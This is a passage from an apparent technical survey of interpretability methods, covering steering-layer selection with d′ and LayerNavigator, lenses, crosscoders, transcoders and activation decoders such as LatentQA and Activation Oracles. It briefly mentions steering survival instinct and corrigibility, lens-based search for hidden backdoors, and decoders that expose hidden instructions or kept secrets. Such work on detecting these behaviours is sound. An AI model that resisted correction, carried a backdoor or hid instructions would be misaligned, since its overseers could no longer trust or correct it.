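d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

For example, if the line is scaled so that the means lie at 1 and −1, three examples with the behaviour might lie at 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, and three without it at −1.6, −1.0 and −0.4. The variances are 0.107 and 0.24, which average 0.173. The square root of that average is 0.416, so d′ = 2 / 0.416 = 4.8. The numerator is always 2 with this scaling, so d′ depends only on how far examples scatter around their own mean, relative to the distance between the means. At a layer with twice the relative scatter, d′ would be 2.4.

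*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) used d′ to compare datasets. Activations were well separated in the nine datasets where steering worked best and overlapped in the nine where it worked worst. Hundia and colleagues asked whether d′ could also be used to choose the layer, with the 22-layer, five-strength sweep described earlier as the standard to match. They tested sycophancy, survival instinct, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction) and myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B.

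They tried two versions. Top-1 steers only at the layer with the highest d′, which takes five runs, one per strength. Top-3 tests the three layers with the highest d′ and keeps the one with the best validation score, which takes 15 runs, compared with 110 for the sweep. They then measured how much of the sweep's improvement each version recovered. On corrigibility in Gemma, accuracy was 0.44 without steering, 0.84 at the top-1 layer and 0.92 at the layer the sweep chose, so top-1 recovered 0.40 / 0.48 = 83% of the gain. The table gives the median over behaviours and models.

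| Task and source of the activations | Top-1 (5 runs) | Top-3 (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over response tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

For the open-ended tasks, each model was told to show the behaviour or its opposite, and its responses became its training examples. Another model then scored the steered responses, and Hundia and colleagues excluded settings that produced broken text. Averaging activations over the response was the most reliable way to choose a layer. With activations from the last response token, d′ was sometimes highest in the wrong part of the model. For three behaviours in Qwen, it was highest at layers 24 to 30, while steering worked best at layers 14 to 18.

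In some cases, the selected layers did much worse than the sweep, which the medians don't show. On multiple-choice hallucination questions, the top-1 layer raised Llama's accuracy from 0.36 to 0.48 and the top-3 layers raised it to 0.66, while the sweep reached 0.80. In Gemma, the top-3 layers reached 0.76 and the sweep reached 0.96. On sycophancy in Llama, both top-1 and top-3 lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82, although there was little to gain because even the sweep reached only 0.88. That drop is two answers out of 50 test questions, so it could be chance, but the hallucination gaps are too large to be chance.

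A high d′ did not guarantee a good choice. The maximum d′ for hallucination was between 5 and 6 in every model, yet hallucination had the largest shortfalls. For survival instinct, d′ never rose above 1.9, yet top-1 matched the sweep on two of the three models. However, d′ did predict how reliably the side of the line on which a steered multiple-choice answer fell showed whether the answer displayed the behaviour. This test was almost always right when d′ was 5 or more and close to chance when d′ was below 2.5. For open-ended responses, it was unreliable at any d′.

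Hundia and colleagues compared d′ only with the full sweep, not with a fixed middle layer, so it is also unclear how much of the recovered gain comes from d′ itself. A fixed layer might have done well. In Llama and Qwen, the best layers for multiple-choice questions were all between 11 and 18, except for sycophancy in Llama. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in each of several models, one layer was best for many datasets (layer 13 in Llama-2-7B and layer 21 in Qwen 1.5 14B, for example).

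*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found instead that the effective layers depended strongly on the concept. Evaluating every concept at one fixed layer made steering look unreliable even when a strong edit existed at another layer. The paper scores layers by the alignment between activations at the end of the prompt, which also requires no steering runs. High-scoring layers were more often effective once the steering strength was right. The two findings may differ because the concepts differ, and a fixed layer is easy to include in any comparison.

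### Ranking several layers to steer together

Top-3 selection tries three layers separately and keeps only the best. Steering at all three might add little, because high-scoring layers are often neighbours, and the exhaustive search on Llama showed that neighbouring layers tend to have similar vectors.

A simple way to choose a set of layers is to apply a threshold. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses each layer's steering vector to classify the examples that produced it, and steers at every layer where the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, is above 0.7. The number of layers steered therefore depends on the behaviour.

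Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, instead rank the layers and steer at the top K together. Their score for a layer is

S = D + C

where D stands for discriminability and C for consistency. D is the share of the variance along the steering direction that comes from the difference between the two sets. It carries much the same information as d′. With equal numbers of examples in each set and the same activations, D = d′² / (d′² + 4), so a d′ of 4.8 gives D = 0.85. C looks at the examples in pairs. For each pair, subtract the activation without the behaviour from the one with it, and calculate the cosine between that difference and the steering vector. C is the average of these cosines. If three pairs have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, then C = 0.7 and S = 1.55.

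Consistency matters because steering adds the same vector for every input, and one vector suits all the pairs if they differ in a similar direction. Consistency also strongly affects the ranking when the two sets separate well, because D can't exceed 1. Raising d′ from 4.8 to 10 increases D only from 0.85 to 0.96.

Sun and colleagues report that LayerNavigator outperforms existing ways of choosing layers, but a later comparison found a smaller advantage. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) tested LayerNavigator on five models and six personality traits and goals, such as conscientiousness. They built the steering vectors from about 700 pairs, tested them on 100 held-out questions and used the same steering strength at every layer. The table shows the average probability of the intended answer, in percent, when steering three layers at once.

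| Model | Unsteered | Random layers | D alone | LayerNavigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 73.4 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 85.8 | 84.1 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 61.6 | 56.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 82.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 |

When the tests with one and two layers are included, LayerNavigator beat random layers in 13 of 15 comparisons, but by an average of only 1.4 percentage points. On the two Llama models, three random layers achieved 80% and 93% of LayerNavigator's gain. This casts some doubt on the 83% that d′ recovered in its own test, since a random layer might also recover a large share.

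D alone did worse than random layers in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and on Qwen-3B it did worse than no steering. This is hard to reconcile with the success of d′, because the two are closely related. Steering strength may explain part of the difference. Hundia and colleagues chose the best of five strengths at each layer, whereas a single fixed strength can be too weak at one layer and too strong at another. They also left out the first ten layers, where steering tends to work poorly.

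Nguyen and colleagues propose a score that favours nearly the opposite property. They treat the differences between paired activations as points and measure the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting them. When the examples become more scattered but the means stay the same, this length increases and D falls. In one case on Qwen-3B, LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23, and the intended answer had a probability of 52%. With layers 33 to 35, chosen using a version of the new score, the probability was 85%.

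The advantage is less clear when all models are counted. Nguyen and colleagues count ten wins over LayerNavigator in the 15 comparisons, but they take the better of two versions of their score each time. The standard version won seven, lost seven and tied one. It and LayerNavigator's score respond in opposite ways to scatter yet perform about equally well, so neither can dependably explain what makes a layer steerable.

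These scores can also be unstable. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, reworded the prompts used to build the vectors, with synonyms or small spelling changes that kept the meaning, and reran LayerNavigator. Its top layer moved by up to 17 positions, though a large move may be harmless if many layers score nearly the same. But they also found that vectors built from reworded prompts withstood rewording better at some layers, and LayerNavigator failed to find those layers.

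Some methods learn the score instead of calculating it from a formula. *REAL*, for example, trains an autoencoder for each head or layer and scores how well its encodings separate the behaviours.

### Choosing a method

Activation patching is the best choice when the behaviour produces a definite answer and a small change to the prompt changes that answer, as in factual recall. It measures an effect on the output, and one pair of prompts is enough to start, with no labelled dataset. It is better to patch whole layers exactly, and in both directions if redundancy is likely. To find heads, neurons or features, it is better to rank the candidates using gradients and then patch the highest-ranked ones.

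For a tendency that shows only in longer responses, d′ or LayerNavigator can shortlist layers if there are enough contrasting examples to build a steering vector. With open-ended text, averaging activations over the response is safest. The shortlisted layers then need testing at several strengths, along with a fixed middle layer for comparison. Testing four layers at five strengths each takes 20 runs, less than a fifth of the full sweep.

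Skipping that test can save little time. Nguyen and colleagues compared their score with the method of Nelwan and Wicaksono, which learns to choose layers from the results of steering on labelled prompts. Averaged over the five models, the learned method raised the probability of the intended answer to 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for the score alone. It took 16 minutes for all six tasks, compared with 8 for the score. The statistics may be the only practical option when there are no labelled prompts, or when a person needs several minutes to judge each response. In those cases, a high score is a reason to try a layer first, but it doesn't show that the layer is the best one to edit.

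## Putting signals from different layers into one representation

Suppose we locate a model's representation of "Texas" at layers 8, 14 and 20. We can't simply average the three activations, because directions change between layers, as we saw with the word directions in Gemma. We can instead convert each activation into scores over the vocabulary, so that every layer's reading is a list of words, or learn a dictionary of features that several layers share.

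### How directions change with depth

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured how much a concept's main direction changes between the start and end of the stretch of layers over which a model assembles the concept. It covered 17 types of concept in 29 model architectures, or 493 combinations. The cosine between the starting and ending directions averaged 0.285. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1, meaning the directions were nearly perpendicular, in 15.4%.

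Comparing raw activations from different layers can match the wrong ideas. For example, in a model whose activations have just two entries, Texas might point along (1, 0) and California along (0, 1) at layer 8. If every direction has turned 90° anticlockwise by layer 20, Texas then points along (0, 1) and California along (−1, 0). The layer-20 vector for Texas has a cosine of 0 with the layer-8 vector for Texas and 1 with the layer-8 vector for California.

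Now suppose the Dallas prompt produces a slightly noisy Texas activation at each layer, (0.9, 0.2) at layer 8 and (0.1, 1.1) at layer 20. Their average is (0.5, 0.65), which in layer-8 coordinates contains more California than Texas. The repair is to turn the layer-20 activation back by 90° first:

R(x, y) = (y, −x)

This gives (1.1, −0.1), and the average becomes (1.0, 0.05). The average points almost entirely along the Texas direction and is closer to the true direction than either layer's activation alone.

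With a real model, we would have to estimate R from data. We run the same text through the model, record pairs of activations (aᵢ at layer 8 and cᵢ at layer 20), and choose the rotation that minimises

Σ ‖R cᵢ − aᵢ‖²

Finding the rotation that best maps one layer's signals onto another's is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. A rotation keeps lengths and angles the same, so it can't correct for a layer that stretches some directions more than others or adds new information. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites two attempts to measure how much of the change between layers is rotation. Bhattacharya and Kolli split each layer's effect into a rotation and a remainder. Fernando and Guitchounts found that rotation dominates in early layers, while late layers come closer to stretching along fixed directions.

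Small changes in direction from layer to layer can add up. If a direction turns by 10° per layer, its versions in neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but those nine layers apart are perpendicular. This would explain why the steering vectors of neighbouring layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct looked so similar, even though directions drift far apart over a whole model. However, *Geometric Evolution Maps* also found large shifts within single layers.

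Two directions can be compared without first combining each one across layers. Both turn together from layer to layer, so their cosine at each layer is meaningful, and these cosines can then be averaged. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares its steering vectors this way, because a vector's versions at different layers are nearly perpendicular, and averaging them first would destroy the relationship between the two vectors being compared. One exception was a direction built from risk-related personas, which kept a cosine of about 0.4–0.5 with itself across 14 to 16 layers.

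### Mapping activations to words

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all end by multiplying by the unembedding matrix U. The coordinates are therefore the words of the vocabulary, and "Texas" is the same coordinate at every layer. The lenses differ in what they do to the activation h first. Leaving out rescaling, the scores are

logit lens: U·h

tuned lens: U·(A·h + b)

Jacobian lens: U·(J·h)

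where A, b and J are different at every layer.

The logit lens applies U to the activation without changing it first. In the two-entry model, suppose the final layer uses the same directions as layer 20, so that U scores Texas along (0, 1). The logit lens then gives the layer-8 Texas vector, (1, 0), a Texas score of 0. Rotating the vector by 90° before applying U gives a score of 1.

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to learn this kind of correction. For each layer, training adjusts A and b to minimise the divergence between the model's final probabilities p and the probabilities q that the lens produces:

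KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

with the sum taken over all words w. The tuned lens therefore preserves whatever in the activation helps to predict the model's output.

That target can also make a tuned lens skip an intermediate idea. Suppose a middle layer represents Texas but not yet Austin, and the model's final probability for Austin is 92%. If the lens reflects the layer's contents and gives Austin 1%, the Austin term adds 0.92 × log(0.92 / 0.01) = 4.2 to the loss. If it gives Austin 90%, the term adds only 0.02. So if Texas often leads to Austin in the training text, training favours a matrix that converts a Texas signal into a high score for Austin. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to look for hidden backdoors, attributes this criticism to Gurnee and colleagues, who argue that the tuned lens captures correlation rather than causation. Barez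 and colleagues report that the tuned lens skipped intermediate steps even more than the logit lens did.

A learned lens can still make the middle of a model much easier to read. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, measured this on a 12-layer, 125-million-parameter model built so that its units act like simple logical tests. In the middle layers, the logit lens had a decoding accuracy of about 0.05–0.08, compared with 0.30–0.36 for a learned linear lens.

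Oskin also traced the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". The logit lens showed words related to this answer only from layer 9 onward. With the tuned lens, "worst" appeared among the top words for the feed-forward block at layer 3, and "opposite" was the top word at layer 5. Oskin concludes that the tuned lens reveals the computation six layers earlier.

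The comparison is uneven because the logit lens readings all come from the last token, while the tuned lens readings come from whichever token gave the most relevant words. That choice may explain some of the six-layer difference. "Worst" is also the final answer, and training rewards the lens for showing final answers early. "Opposite" is better evidence because it is an intermediate step, which suggests that a tuned lens doesn't always skip ahead to the answer. These results come from one training run of an unusual model, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other models.

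The Jacobian lens has no training target to reward an early guess. Written as derivatives, its matrix of average effects is

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

over prompts and over all pairs of tokens where t′ is the same as t or comes later. On the Dallas prompt alone, strengthening Texas would raise the score for Austin. Over a thousand varied prompts, the more consistent effect should be to make the model more likely to say "Texas" itself at some point, which is why the lens can show the intermediate idea.

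Averaging also loses information. If a direction raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens shows no effect. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant called the J++-lens, which sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the derivatives within each cluster. The J++-lens then combines the eight matrices, giving each a positive or negative weight.

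*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) looks at which pairs of tokens contribute most to the average. Large derivatives occur mostly where t′ = t, so that the activation affects the output at its own token, and at a few tokens with strong links to many others. The paper proposes keeping only the pairs with the largest derivatives and treats the rest as noise. Leaving out the pairs with t′ = t should then remove the words the model is about to output and keep the concepts it carries forward.

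The Jacobian lens also gives a direction for each word at each layer, which is the word's row of U·J. An editor can therefore push towards "California" at layers 8, 14 and 20 using three different vectors, without averaging anything. Zahedi and colleagues found that these directions were suited to changing what later tokens pick up, while logit lens directions were suited to changing a token's own output.

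Any map into vocabulary space works poorly for ideas that have no single-token name. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If the lens shows only "photo", the reader can't tell which word it belongs to. In Oskin's model, 78% of the feed-forward units responded decisively to particular inputs, but the logit lens could match the output of only 39% to a recognisable category of words. The Jacobian lens is also limited to a middle band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

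### Sharing one dictionary of features

Sparse autoencoders learn their own dictionaries of directions, so they don't depend on the vocabulary. But researchers usually train one per layer, and the feature numbering is arbitrary, so feature 500 at layer 8 is unrelated to feature 500 at layer 20.

Lawson and colleagues introduced the multi-layer sparse autoencoder in 2024. It applies the same encoder and decoder to every layer, which works well for ideas whose directions stay the same across layers. But in the two-entry model, a feature that responds to the direction (0, 1) would be active for California at layer 8 and for Texas at layer 20.

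Crosscoders, introduced the same year by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, give each layer its own encoder and decoder but only one set of features. With activations h₁ to h_L from L layers, the features are

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + E_L h_L + b)

where E_l is the encoder for layer l, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each layer's decoder D_l then reconstructs that layer's activation:

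ĥ_l = D_l z + c_l

Training minimises

Σ_l ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² + λ Σ_j z_j Σ_l ‖d_lj‖

where d_lj is the direction that feature j adds at layer l. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features inactive. In this standard form, the crosscoder reconstructs the same layers it takes as input. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this an acausal crosscoder, while a causal one predicts later layers from earlier ones.

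For example, take a Texas feature that spans three layers, with decoder directions (1, 0) at layer 8, (0.6, 0.8) at layer 14 and (0, 1) at layer 20. Its encoder takes the dot product of each layer's activation with that layer's direction and averages the three results. Suppose a prompt gives these activations:

| Layer | Activation | Dot product | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
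| 8 | (2.1, 0.3) | 2.1 | (2.0, 0) | 0.10 |
| 14 | (1.0, 1.5) | 1.8 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.05 |
| 20 | (−0.2, 2.1) | 2.1 | (0, 2.0) | 0.05 |

The feature's value is (2.1 + 1.8 + 2.1) / 3 = 2.0. Multiplying the three directions by 2.0 gives the reconstructions, with a total error of 0.20. With λ = 0.01, the second term adds 0.01 × 2.0 × 3 = 0.06, for a loss of 0.26. To steer with this feature, we could raise its value by 1, which edits all three layers at once by adding (1, 0) at layer 8, (0.6, 0.8) at layer 14 and (0, 1) at layer 20.

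The same decoders also work with an encoder that reads only layer 20. The feature's value would then be 2.1, and the total error would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23. The feature would still add a direction at layers 8, 14 and 20, so someone who looked only at the decoders would wrongly think it combined evidence from all three.

### Features that only appear shared

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that standard crosscoders mostly learn features like this. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four models, the largest of which was Gemma2-2B. For each feature, they calculated

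coherence = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈) / (largest of the eight)

which ranges from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to 8, when all layers count equally. They used two versions of s. In norm coherence, it is the length of the feature's decoder direction at a layer. In functional coherence, it is the average relative change in the feature's value when that layer's input is set to zero.

In the three-layer example, the maximum coherence is 3. Both encoders have a norm coherence of 3 because all the decoder directions have length 1. With the averaging encoder, removing layer 8, 14 or 20 reduces the feature's value by 35%, 30% or 35% respectively, so its functional coherence is 1.00 / 0.35 = 2.9. The encoder that uses only layer 20 has a functional coherence of 1. In the crosscoder for Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of a maximum of 8, while functional coherence averaged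 about 2.

Low functional coherence isn't necessarily a fault, since the residual stream carries much of the same information to later layers and one layer may be enough to identify an idea. But on three of the four models Demou and colleagues tested, crosscoder features were much worse at identifying categories than features from separate autoencoders. The six classification tasks included identifying the sentiment of reviews and the programming language of code.

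Their alternative, the fmxcoder, builds each feature's encoder and decoder directions from a small set of components that all layers share (factorisation). During training, it also sets each layer's input to zero 5% of the time, while still requiring the features to reconstruct every layer (masking). In the three-layer example, if layer 20 is missing, the encoder that uses only that layer gives a value of 0 and a total error of 12.2, while the averaging encoder still gives 1.3, with an error of 1.7. The table shows average F1 scores on the six tasks, out of 100.

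| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Factorisation only | Factorisation and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorisation alone gave the best classification scores on every model but did not increase functional coherence. Adding masking doubled coherence but lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points. So the higher scores can't be due to features drawing on more layers.

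There is some evidence that features with high functional coherence are easier to interpret. In Gemma2-2B, a feature that responded to US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while one that responded to digits had 1.0. Another language model judged 3,319 features to have a clear meaning in the fmxcoder with masking, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. The two differ in both factorisation and masking, so the comparison doesn't show which helped.

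Sharing features also affects reconstruction. The standard crosscoder had a higher error than separate autoencoders on all four models, roughly double on Gemma2-2B (3.29 against 1.58). Both versions of the fmxcoder reduced the crosscoder's error by 25–50% on most models. Compared with separate autoencoders, their error was about the same on the two Pythia models, lower on GPT2-Small, and still about 30% higher on Gemma2-2B. Each result comes from a single training run, and Demou and colleagues did not test whether the fmxcoder's features are better for steering.

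### Features that act on later layers

Cross-layer transcoders, also from Anthropic, describe what the feed-forward blocks compute. Each feature takes its value from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and every later one. If z_k holds the features at layer k, the reconstructed output at layer l is

m̂_l = D_(1→l) z₁ + D_(2→l) z₂ + … + D_(l→l) z_l

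A single Texas feature at layer 8 can therefore account for contributions at layers 8, 14 and 20. The Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues suppressed in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a transcoder of this kind. Unlike a crosscoder, such a transcoder doesn't give the layers one shared set of coordinates. If the model also has a Texas feature at layer 20, it is a separate entry that someone has to match with the one at layer 8.

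The number of decoders grows with the square of the depth. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, so a complete cross-layer transcoder needs 26 encoders and 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 decoders. With 16,384 features per layer, that makes

377 × 16,384 × 2,304 ≈ 14.2 billion parameters,

several times as many as the model has. A crosscoder with 16,384 features in total would need about 2 billion. For the larger Gemma-2-9B, Barez and colleagues report that training a full set took about 3,844 hours of H100 processor time. Open tools such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training these transcoders, make the work easier to set up.

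Replacing all the feed-forward blocks in an 18-layer model with their reconstructions left the top predicted word unchanged on only about half of the prompts. To reproduce the model's activations exactly on a single prompt, researchers must fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their original values and add a correction at each layer. Because the attention weights are fixed, an explanation based on this setup may miss changes in attention that an edit would cause in the real model.

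*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured, in two open transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, how much of each feature's decoder acts on later layers. For most features that didn't correspond to a single neuron, the share was above 80%. The late layers also had a group of features that closely matched individual neurons, with a share of around 50%. These figures use decoder lengths, so they show where a feature can contribute but not how much the later layers depend on it.

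### Steering with shared features

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compared several of these dictionaries as tools for steering and introduced their own, S2S. In S2S, every layer has a separate dictionary, and training links each one to the next. S2S uses the features at one layer to predict the next layer's activation, then uses that layer's encoder to turn the prediction into features. Training reduces the difference between these predicted features and the features the encoder computes from the real activation. It starts at the last layer, where the target is the model's output, and moves back through the earlier layers.

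They calculated steering vectors as differences of means, using feature values instead of activations, and added these vectors to the features at every layer. To compare the methods fairly, they adjusted the strength of each one until all of them changed the model's output probabilities by the same amount. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. The sentiment column gives the change in the probability that a classifier rates the text as positive, and the truthfulness column gives the gain in accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

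| Dictionary | Sentiment | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One encoder for all layers | 0.127 | 0.248 |
| Separate autoencoders | 0.139 | 0.274 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.160 | 0.362 |
| Crosscoder | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| Separate autoencoders trained on the model's output | 0.171 | 0.403 |
| S2S | 0.186 | 0.458 |

S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and its lead over every alternative was statistically significant in 12. Using one encoder for all layers gave the weakest steering on GPT-2 Medium, as we would expect if directions change with depth.

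But it isn't clear that steering is more effective because the layers are linked. Separate autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output had a larger effect than crosscoders in 14 of the 16 combinations, even though their features aren't linked across layers. Training on the output may matter at least as much, and S2S also does this at its last layer.

Kaneko and colleagues measured the gains against an unusual baseline, an unsteered model in which every layer already passed through the dictionary. Each pass adds some reconstruction error, so a gain of 0.458 doesn't mean that the steered model was 46 percentage points more accurate than the original.

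S2S makes it easier to follow a feature through the model. In GPT-2 Large, a feature that responded to praise such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor at each layer from 14 to 17. Another feature, for speech, split into one for the content and one for the speaker.

### Combining all three steps

A complete system would locate the layers that matter, map their signals into one representation, and use that representation to read or edit the model. Each method above does only part of this.

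| Method | Locates the signal | Links the layers | Reads or edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit and tuned lenses | No | Through the vocabulary | Mainly reads |
| Jacobian lens | No | Through the vocabulary | Both |
| Crosscoder | No | Through one set of features | Both |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Yes, by tracing features that affect an answer | Partly, through its decoders | Both |
| S2S | No, edits every layer | Through links between neighbouring dictionaries | Both |
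| Flow graphs | Yes, by tracing a feature back through earlier layers | Through matches between separate dictionaries | Both |

Other methods do not use a shared representation. *REAL* locates and edits components but learns a separate codebook for each one. An activation decoder can take several layers as separate inputs and learn how they relate.

Flow graphs come close to a complete system. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) built them from existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. They compared the decoder direction of a feature at one layer with those of all the features in the previous layer's residual stream and in the outputs of the current layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. The closest match in each place is a possible source of the feature. Repeating this one layer at a time traces the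 feature back to the bottom of the model. Short steps help because a direction that turns by 10° per layer is easy to follow between neighbouring layers, even if the directions in the first and last layers are perpendicular.

Laptev and colleagues checked the matches by removing a feature's supposed source and measuring whether the feature switched off. Choosing the closest match worked better than choosing at random among the five closest, so the similarity between directions carries some information about cause and effect.

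They then tried to stop the model from writing about advanced physics after a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. They chose ten features from published descriptions, nine of them in layers 18 to 24, and used flow graphs to find related features in other layers. They scored each edit by multiplying a measure of how little physics remained in the text by a measure of the text's coherence. Removing the related features at every layer up to a chosen one scored higher than removing those at a single layer, and both scored higher than removing only the original ten. The results also depended less on the strength of the edit. When they used the graphs to add a topic, editing several layers usually made the topic stronger but could make the text less coherent.

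This is encouraging but limited evidence for combining layers. The removal test used one topic and one prompt, and people chose the starting features and decided which related ones to keep. Editing more layers also changes the model more, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger edit rather than from finding the right features. The method does not combine the features into a single representation. A crosscoder trained on the layers identified by localisation could do that, and its decoders would provide a matching edit for each layer.

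## Reading several layers at once with a language-model decoder

An activation decoder can read several layers together without first converting their activations into shared coordinates. It takes activations in place of some of the words in its prompt and learns from examples what they mean. If the prompt contains activations from five layers, the decoder can learn to interpret each layer differently, even though directions change with depth. However, most decoders so far read one layer at a time, and the few comparisons with single-layer reading show fairly small gains from using several layers.

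### Training a decoder to answer questions

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) built 16,732 training examples, each consisting of activations, a question about them and the answer. To make an example, they give Llama-3-8B-Instruct an instruction followed by an ordinary request, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" They record the activations, and another language model writes questions and answers about the reply. For this prompt, the question might be "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate".

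The decoder starts as a copy of the model it reads. Its prompt is a series of placeholder tokens followed by the question, and the recorded activations replace the placeholders' activations at a chosen layer. Training adjusts a LoRA, a small set of weights added to the decoder's original weights, to make the correct answer more probable.

A decoder could do well on these examples by finding the word "pirate" in the instruction's activations. So in some examples, Pan and colleagues supply only the activations for "What color is the sky?" These still contain information about the pirate, because attention carries it forward from the instruction.

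The decoder method requires choosing a layer to read in the original model and a layer to write to in the decoder. Pan and colleagues tried five of each, which meant training 25 decoders. The table shows the error on held-out questions (lower is better).

| Layer written to | Reading layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 22 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.165 | 1.114 | 1.013 | 1.039 | 1.067 |
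| 7 | 1.277 | 1.024 | 1.017 | 1.049 | 1.084 |
| 15 | 1.374 | 1.119 | 1.076 | 1.102 | 1.129 |
| 22 | 1.435 | 1.222 | 1.171 | 1.168 | 1.176 |
| 30 | 1.564 | 1.311 | 1.269 | 1.268 | 1.261 |

They chose to read layer 15, halfway up the model, and write to layer 0, which gives the decoder the most layers to process the activation. Except when reading layer 0, the choice of layer to read mattered less than the choice of layer to write to. Reading layer 22 instead of 15 raised the error by only 0.026, so the sweep is better evidence for reading from the middle of the model than for layer 15 in particular.

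In one test, the original model had a hidden instruction to imitate one of 25 scientists. The decoder received only the activations for the user's messages, while GPT-4 read the whole conversation, including the replies. The decoder identified the right scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4.

### One decoder for several depths

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended the first version of this work, which Pan and colleagues had released in December 2024. Karvonen's team wanted a decoder that could answer questions very different from those in its training, so they trained it on about a million examples: 64,000 questions of the kind above, 336,000 yes-or-no questions about short texts, and 600,000 exercises in predicting the words before or after the recorded activations. The prediction exercises need no labels, so they can use any text.

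The activations in each example come from a single layer, at 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's depth, and the prompt states the layer number. An Activation Oracle therefore learns to read three depths, but never sees them together. The decoder adds each recorded activation v to its own activation h at a placeholder, after its second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, and adding either v = (0, 20) or v = (0, 2) by this formula gives (3, 9). Only the direction of v matters, so a layer with longer vectors doesn't overwhelm the decoder.

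For most tests, Karvonen and colleagues used the layer at 50% depth, because middle layers had worked best in LatentQA's sweep. On yes-or-no questions, the decoder did about equally well at depths from 25% to 75%, including 33% and 66%, which it had not seen in training. It did much worse at 0% and 10%. On three tests with models trained to keep a secret, it did worse at 75% than at 50%. One decoder can evidently learn to read several layers and cope with those in between, but someone still has to choose which layer to give it.

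### One layer against five

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tested whether giving the decoder several layers together helps. They trained decoders for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and scored them on AObench, their own set of 11 tasks, where 0 is chance. The best single layer was layer 22, which is 62% of the way through the model. Decoders given layers 21 to 25 together scored higher. The table compares these gains with those from other changes to the recipe.

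| Change | Compared with | Gain on AObench |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 | Layer 18 | 0.025 |
| Layers 21–25 together | Probably layer 18 | 0.05 |
| Prediction exercises on the model's own reasoning | Exercises on web text | 0.030 |
| New questions and answers | LatentQA's questions | 0.066 |
| All changes, including stronger injection | Original recipe | 0.191 |

Bauer and colleagues report a gain of 0.05 from using five layers but do not name the baseline. The wording suggests it is layer 18, in which case five layers scored only about 0.025 above layer 22, a well-chosen single layer. If the baseline is instead layer 22, five layers scored 0.075 above layer 18. That reading fits less well with their advice that choosing a single layer at about 65% depth captures most of the gain.

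Under either interpretation, better questions helped more than extra layers. LatentQA's questions are often about details of a prompt that may not be recoverable from the activations, so training on them can teach a decoder to guess or answer vaguely. For the new questions, another language model split Qwen's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part. The aim was to find questions that a decoder might answer from the first part's activations but could not answer from its text alone.

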